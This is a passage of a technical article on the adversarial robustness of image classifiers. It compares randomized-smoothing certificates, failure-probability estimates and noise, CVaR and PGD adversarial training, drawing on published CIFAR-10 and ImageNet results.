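The formula shows why the proxy weakens as the radius grows. Establishing a rate of 0.08% takes about 1,200 calibration images, so 500 are too few even if none of them is a false approval. A more compute-intensive calibration, with up to 20,000 noisy copies of each image, avoids some of this loss. With that calibration, the proxy approved 38.9% of images for the vision transformer at a radius of 0.75, while the full certificate approved 59.8%.

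The proxy can also serve as a first filter, with the full certificate run only on the images that the proxy rejects. At a radius of 0.14, this combination took an average of 829 passes per image and approved 72.4% of images, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing alone. The difference equals the measured rate of false approvals, so the extra images are those that the full certificate would have rejected.

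The 5% limit applies to all inputs, including those the proxy refuses. At a radius of 0.5, the proxy approved 29% of images, so the guarantee alone would allow about one approval in six to be wrong. The measured rate of wrong approvals was much lower, at 0.26% of all images. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the proxy where a limited share of errors is acceptable, such as in auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

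The guarantee also assumes that the attacker does not control which clean images arrive. An attacker who did could keep submitting perturbed versions of the few images on which the proxy is wrong. The full smoothing certificate covers each image separately, so choosing the images gains the attacker nothing beyond the certificate's stated error probability.

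## What a low failure probability says about attacks

Randomized smoothing converts a low failure probability into protection against attackers, but only for the smoothed classifier. For a network deployed without smoothing, a low p means random perturbations rarely cause failures. How far an attacker has to move the image depends on the shape of the region where the network fails.

### A flat boundary

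Suppose that the decision boundary near an image is flat, and that every pixel value receives independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. This part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. If the boundary lies at distance d, then

p = Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ is again the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point. A failure probability of one in a million puts the boundary 4.75σ away.

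Random perturbations are much longer than the distance to the boundary. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the noise is typically √150,528·σ long, or about 388σ. Nearly all of that length runs parallel to the boundary. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary needs a step about 1/82 as long as a typical random perturbation.

| p | Distance to a flat boundary | Noise length divided by that distance |
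|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 2.33σ | 167 |
| 10⁻³ | 3.09σ | 126 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 4.75σ | 82 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 6.00σ | 65 |
| 10⁻¹² | 7.03σ | 55 |

Lowering the failure probability p from 1% to one in a trillion only triples the distance to a flat decision boundary. At 388σ, p would be about 10^−32,690, which is far too small to measure by sampling.

The gap is wider still for uniform noise in a box. A linear classifier might give all 150,528 values weights of equal magnitude and fail once in a million draws when each value changes at random by up to eight brightness steps. An attacker could make this classifier fail by changing one in every 18 values by a single step.

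### Where the samples land

Sampling uniformly from a ball instead of adding normal noise does not help, because nearly all samples still lie far from the center. The share of an n-dimensional ball that lies within a fraction s of its radius is sⁿ. With 150,528 dimensions, half of all samples fall in the outermost 0.0005% of the radius, and the probability that a sample falls in the inner 99% is about 10^−657. The length of normal noise is also concentrated, varying by only about 0.7σ around 388σ.

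A test at one radius therefore gives almost no direct evidence about smaller perturbations. If the boundary is flat, p falls as the radius shrinks, so a test at the largest radius covers the smaller ones. An analyst who cannot assume a flat boundary has to test several radii and divide δ among the tests.

Even at the right radius, a random perturbation is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed in advance, with typically 1/388 of its length along that direction.

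### Noise errors and the nearest adversarial example

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that the flat model predicts attack distances well, even though real decision boundaries are not flat. For each test image, they measured the σ at which the classifier mislabels 1% of noisy copies. A flat boundary would then be 2.33σ away, and they compared this prediction with the distance to the nearest error a PGD attack found.

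The networks were CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on clean images, noisy images or adversarial examples, and ImageNet classifiers trained with and without noise. Most of the results lay close to the prediction, so these networks' adversarial examples are about as close as their error rates in noise would suggest, and no unusual boundary is needed to explain them. At σ = 0.1, for example, a linear classifier that misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of an image has an error at a distance of 0.23 from that image, although typical noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a length of 5.54. The correlations that Baluta and colleagues found between hardness and attack size are consistent with this relationship.

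Individual images fit the formula less closely. On one CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.04, the network labelled 0.21% of noisy copies as a frog. The formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.115 from the image, and the attack found one at 0.159. (The paper prints a prediction of 0.081, which would fit a rate of 2.1%.) On an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". The predicted distance was 0.246, and an attack aimed at a particular wrong label found an error at 0.189. An attack free to choose any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about ten times closer than predicted, which is possible because the prediction uses only the rate for "miniature poodle" and other wrong labels can be closer.

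Ford and colleagues also used noise to check published defences. Several ImageNet defences had blocked gradient-based attacks by making gradients useless, without removing adversarial examples. None of them reduced errors under Gaussian noise. This check takes little computation, and a defence that is supposed to move the decision boundary away from inputs but leaves these errors unchanged deserves suspicion.

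### Three shapes with the same failure probability

The flat model describes how those networks behaved, but failure regions can have other shapes. Each of these failure regions has a failure probability p of about 10⁻⁶ under normal noise on a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

| Region where the classifier fails | Distance to the nearest failure |
|---|---|
| Everything more than 391σ from the image | 391σ |
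| Everything beyond a flat boundary | 4.75σ |
| A cone that starts beside the image and widens outwards | As small as the gap between image and cone |

An upper bound on p does not guarantee a minimum distance to the nearest failure. That failure can be much farther away than the flat model predicts if the boundary curves around the image, and much closer if a narrow failure region extends toward the image.

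The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a limit that holds for any shape of failure region, but it applies to the noisy copies rather than the original image. If a classifier fails on a share p of noisy copies, with p below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(p) of a failure. For p = 10⁻⁶, that distance is again 4.75σ. In the first row of the table, the original image is 391σ from the nearest failure, but a typical noisy copy is only about 3σ from one.

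Ford and colleagues estimated this median distance by attacking 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, and found that five networks were already close to the limit. To increase the distance further, the networks would have to make far fewer errors on noisy images. Doubling it from 2.33σ to 4.65σ, for instance, would require cutting the error rate from 1% to at most 1.6 in a million.

The flat model can fail for adversarially trained networks, so their error rates under noise are a poor guide to how far away adversarial examples are. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed from the flat model most. Its adversarial examples were farther away than the flat model predicted from its error rate under noise. An adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks better than an ordinary one but was no more accurate under noise.

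### Chance or search

Webb and colleagues say that p may be the wrong measure when there is "an explicit and effective adversary". The distance to the closest counterexample may then matter more than how common counterexamples are. They add that their splitting method could miss all the counterexamples, because their total probability may be below P_min or even zero. They still prefer p to formal verification for perturbations that arise by chance and for networks too large to verify.

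*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* presents its average failure rate as a complement to worst-case measures. Its main example is a network that diagnoses disease from scans taken on imperfect equipment. One version withstands every perturbation on 80% of scans but often fails under random noise on the other 20%. A second version withstands 95% of random perturbations overall but is fully robust on far fewer scans. The paper favors the second version. That is right if the first version fails on more than a quarter of the perturbations of the scans where it is not fully robust, because its overall failure rate then exceeds 5%. If it fails on less than a quarter of them, the first version is better by both measures.

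Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) raise a stronger objection to worst-case training in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*. They argue that it overcompensates for rare events, because adversarial examples seem to come from regions of very small volume. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also describes adversarial training as too conservative. But a small volume protects only against random perturbations. An attacker with the network's gradients can use them to search for the region, so its volume makes little difference.

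Ford and colleagues point out that a model that still makes errors on randomly corrupted images is not yet secure. If the noise stays within the range an attacker is allowed to use, any failure probability p above zero means that an adversarial example exists. A low p is therefore necessary for security but not sufficient.

Even without an attacker, a classifier with a low p will fail many times if it is used heavily enough. With p = 10⁻⁶, a billion random inputs produce about 1,000 failures, and the count is between 938 and 1,062 about 95% of the time. For a 99% chance of no failures in a billion inputs, p must be about 10⁻¹¹. Establishing that with the zero-failure rule would take 460 billion draws at δ = 0.01.

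If the failure probability is 10⁻⁶, an attacker who can only guess at random has a 63% chance of at least one success in a million tries, so a limit on queries would help. The limit would not stop an attacker who can run the search on a copy of the network. If one input in a million comes from an attacker who always succeeds, attacks cause as many failures as chance does.

### Training on random noise

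The simplest way to lower p is to add one random perturbation to each image every time it appears in training. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* derives this old technique as a way to minimise the average loss under the perturbation distribution. In its experiments, one perturbation per image worked about as well as five, so training takes no longer than usual. The table gives the paper's 2019 results as accuracies on CIFAR-10 test images, with noise and attack sizes converted to approximate brightness steps.

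| Training | Clean images | Noise, ±8 | Noise, ±25 | PGD attack, ±8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
| Noise, ±8 | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| Noise, ±25 | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% | 3.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD), ±8 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% | 40.1% |

Noise training gave the best accuracy under the noise it was trained for, but almost no protection against attack. PGD training took about six times as long and came within about four points of the best result at each noise level. At ±8, nearly all of that gap already existed on clean images. Mild noise did not lower the PGD-trained network's accuracy, and the stronger noise lowered it by only two points.

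The networks also differ in how their failures are spread over images. Both the noise-trained and the adversarially trained network classified more than 80% of test images correctly under practically every perturbation. The adversarially trained network misclassified most of its remaining images under practically every perturbation, while the noise-trained network classified many of its remaining images correctly under only some perturbations. The paper counts this in favour of noise training, because more patients would get a correct diagnosis. The adversarially trained network is more stable when p measures label changes instead of errors, since an image that always receives the same wrong label then has a p of zero.

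Robustness to noise also carries over better to new images than robustness to attacks does. The adversarially trained network withstood the attack on 67.3% of its training images but only 40.1% of test images. Accuracy under noise differed by at most about nine points between training and test images. The paper proves an upper bound on this gap that grows only with the logarithm of the network's width. For worst-case training, it cites a lower bound on a measure of complexity, and this bound grows with the square root of the number of inputs. That bound is consistent with the large gap in the experiment, but it does not prove that the gap must be large.

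### Ignoring the worst perturbations

Robey and colleagues aim for a compromise between average-case and worst-case robustness by training a network to give the correct label on all but a share θ of perturbations. Optimising this directly is difficult, so they minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the share θ of perturbations with the highest loss. For each training image, their algorithm draws random perturbations, finds the loss level that a share θ of them exceed, and adjusts the network to reduce the losses above that level.

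Their theory uses the same geometry as the flat boundary. Suppose two classes of points have normal distributions, and perturbations are uniform in a ball of radius r. Requiring complete robustness has the same effect on the best linear classifier as moving each class centre a distance r towards the midpoint between them. If the classifier may fail on a share θ of perturbations, the centres move only by the distance from the ball's centre at which a flat cut removes that share of the ball. With 150,528 dimensions and θ = 10⁻⁶, this distance is about r/82.

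For any fixed θ above zero, the drop in accuracy therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows, roughly as one over its square root, but for θ = 0 it does not. The drop is small for θ above zero because the classifier protects only 1/82 of the distance that an attacker may use. Robey and colleagues instead take the difference between the two cases as evidence that worst-case training is too conservative.

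They also construct learning problems in which full robustness needs many more training examples than ordinary learning, while robustness to most perturbations does not. The construction does not show that image classification is one of these problems.

The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results for changes of up to eight brightness steps. The last column is the previous column divided by clean accuracy, which approximates the share among images that the network classifies correctly without noise. DALE is another form of adversarial training.

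| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD attack | Correct on at least 99% of perturbations | Same, among correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% | 84% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% | 98% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.8% | 50.0% | 82.9% | 98% |
| CVaR | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% | 94% |

Robey and colleagues report a lead of more than six points over every other method in the fourth column, although the lead over DALE is 5.7 points. The order reverses in the last column. Adversarial training produced more stable predictions, and CVaR training scored higher because it classified more images correctly to begin with.

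The trade-off was much smaller on MNIST. PGD training reduced clean accuracy by 0.2 points compared with ordinary training and scored within 0.2 points of CVaR on the 99% measure. Its accuracy under attack was 94.5%, compared with 26.0% for CVaR.

### The cost of adversarial training

PRBench, the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, covers 13 training methods and 229 networks. It scores robustness only on images that the network classifies correctly without noise. Zhang and colleagues criticise Robey and colleagues' code for including misclassified images, arguing that a network that stays wrong under noise is not robust. Robey and colleagues' published definition already counts an image that stays misclassified as a failure, so the main difference is that PRBench divides by the number of correctly classified images, while Robey and colleagues divide by the number of all images.

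The table shows the benchmark's results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with noise sizes measured on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks. AT-PR is a hybrid that runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of failures.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Failures, noise ±0.03 | Failures, noise ±0.1 | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
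|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 2.4% | 38.4% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.9% | 17.7% | 0.0% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 1.3% | 21.4% | 0.0% | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 44.0% | 160 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 0.4% | 3.4% | 46.3% | 30 |

Adversarial training lowered the average p by a factor of about six under mild noise and eleven under stronger noise. Under normal and Laplace noise, it also lowered p more than noise training did, even when the noise training used the same kind of noise. The CVaR network appeared to withstand a 20-step PGD attack on 33% of images, but its accuracy fell to zero under the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, so PGD had evidently missed adversarial examples.

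Zhang and colleagues say the improvement in p comes "for free" with adversarial training, and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. But PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 11 points. Accuracy under noise is roughly clean accuracy multiplied by the share of perturbations survived. At ±0.03, this is 93.3% for the noise-trained network and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one. Under mild random noise alone, the adversarially trained network would therefore make more than twice as many errors, despite its lower p.

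At ±0.1, the order changes, with PGD training ahead by 81.0% to 77.5%, partly because the noise-trained network was trained on weaker noise. In the 2019 table, a network trained on noise of about this size beat the PGD-trained network by 89.9% to 86.1%, with nearly the same clean accuracy.

A network with a lower p under pixel noise does not always have a lower p under other random changes. In Ford and colleagues' tests, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55.3% accurate under the most severe contrast change, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network. Fog had a similar effect. In PRoA's tests, robust training also lowered the certified share for every functional perturbation except blur.

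### A method that gives up some attack resistance

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) gives the most recent comparison. Its method finds adversarial examples by combining gradient steps with random noise, then gives slightly less weight to the examples with the highest loss. Compared with PGD training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the method raised average survival from 77.0% to 80.6% under the strongest noise tested, but by only 0.3 points under the weakest. Accuracy under PGD attack fell from 45.8% to 32.5%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 82%.

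The method starts from a lower bound on the chance of surviving a random perturbation. The bound is written in terms of the divergence between two distributions, but the terms cancel to leave Markov's inequality applied to the loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, every misclassified point has a loss of at least ln 2, so

p ≤ (average loss under random noise) / ln 2

An average loss of 0.07 therefore guarantees a p of at most about 10%. The direct way to improve this bound is to lower the average loss under noise, which is what ordinary noise training does. This agrees with the paper's own convergence theorem, in which the ideal gradient estimate converges to the average gradient under random noise.

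The practical algorithm uses much weaker weights than the theory does. At the example setting of 0.001, an adversarial example with a loss of 10 gets only 1% less weight than one with a loss of zero. Zhang and colleagues credit the weights with a gain of 3.1 points in one CIFAR-100 test, but such a small difference in weight seems unlikely to explain it. The gain could plausibly come from variation between training runs, and the results table gives no error ranges. The fall in attack resistance probably comes from how the method generates its examples, since a version without the weights had almost the same accuracy under attack.

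### How many inputs are attacks

The PRBench results allow a rough calculation of when each kind of training is preferable. Suppose that some inputs come from an attacker as strong as AutoAttack and the rest carry random noise of ±0.03. The noise-trained network correctly classifies 93.3% of the noisy inputs and none of the attacked ones. The adversarially trained network correctly classifies 83.5% of the noisy inputs and 46.3% of the attacked ones, so it makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 17% of inputs are attacked.

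That treats every error as equally harmful. If an error under attack does 100 times as much damage, because the attacker chooses when and where it happens, adversarial training becomes preferable once q exceeds about 0.2%. Sampling perturbations can estimate the accuracy under noise, but estimating q and the relative damage requires knowing who might attack the system and what they could gain.
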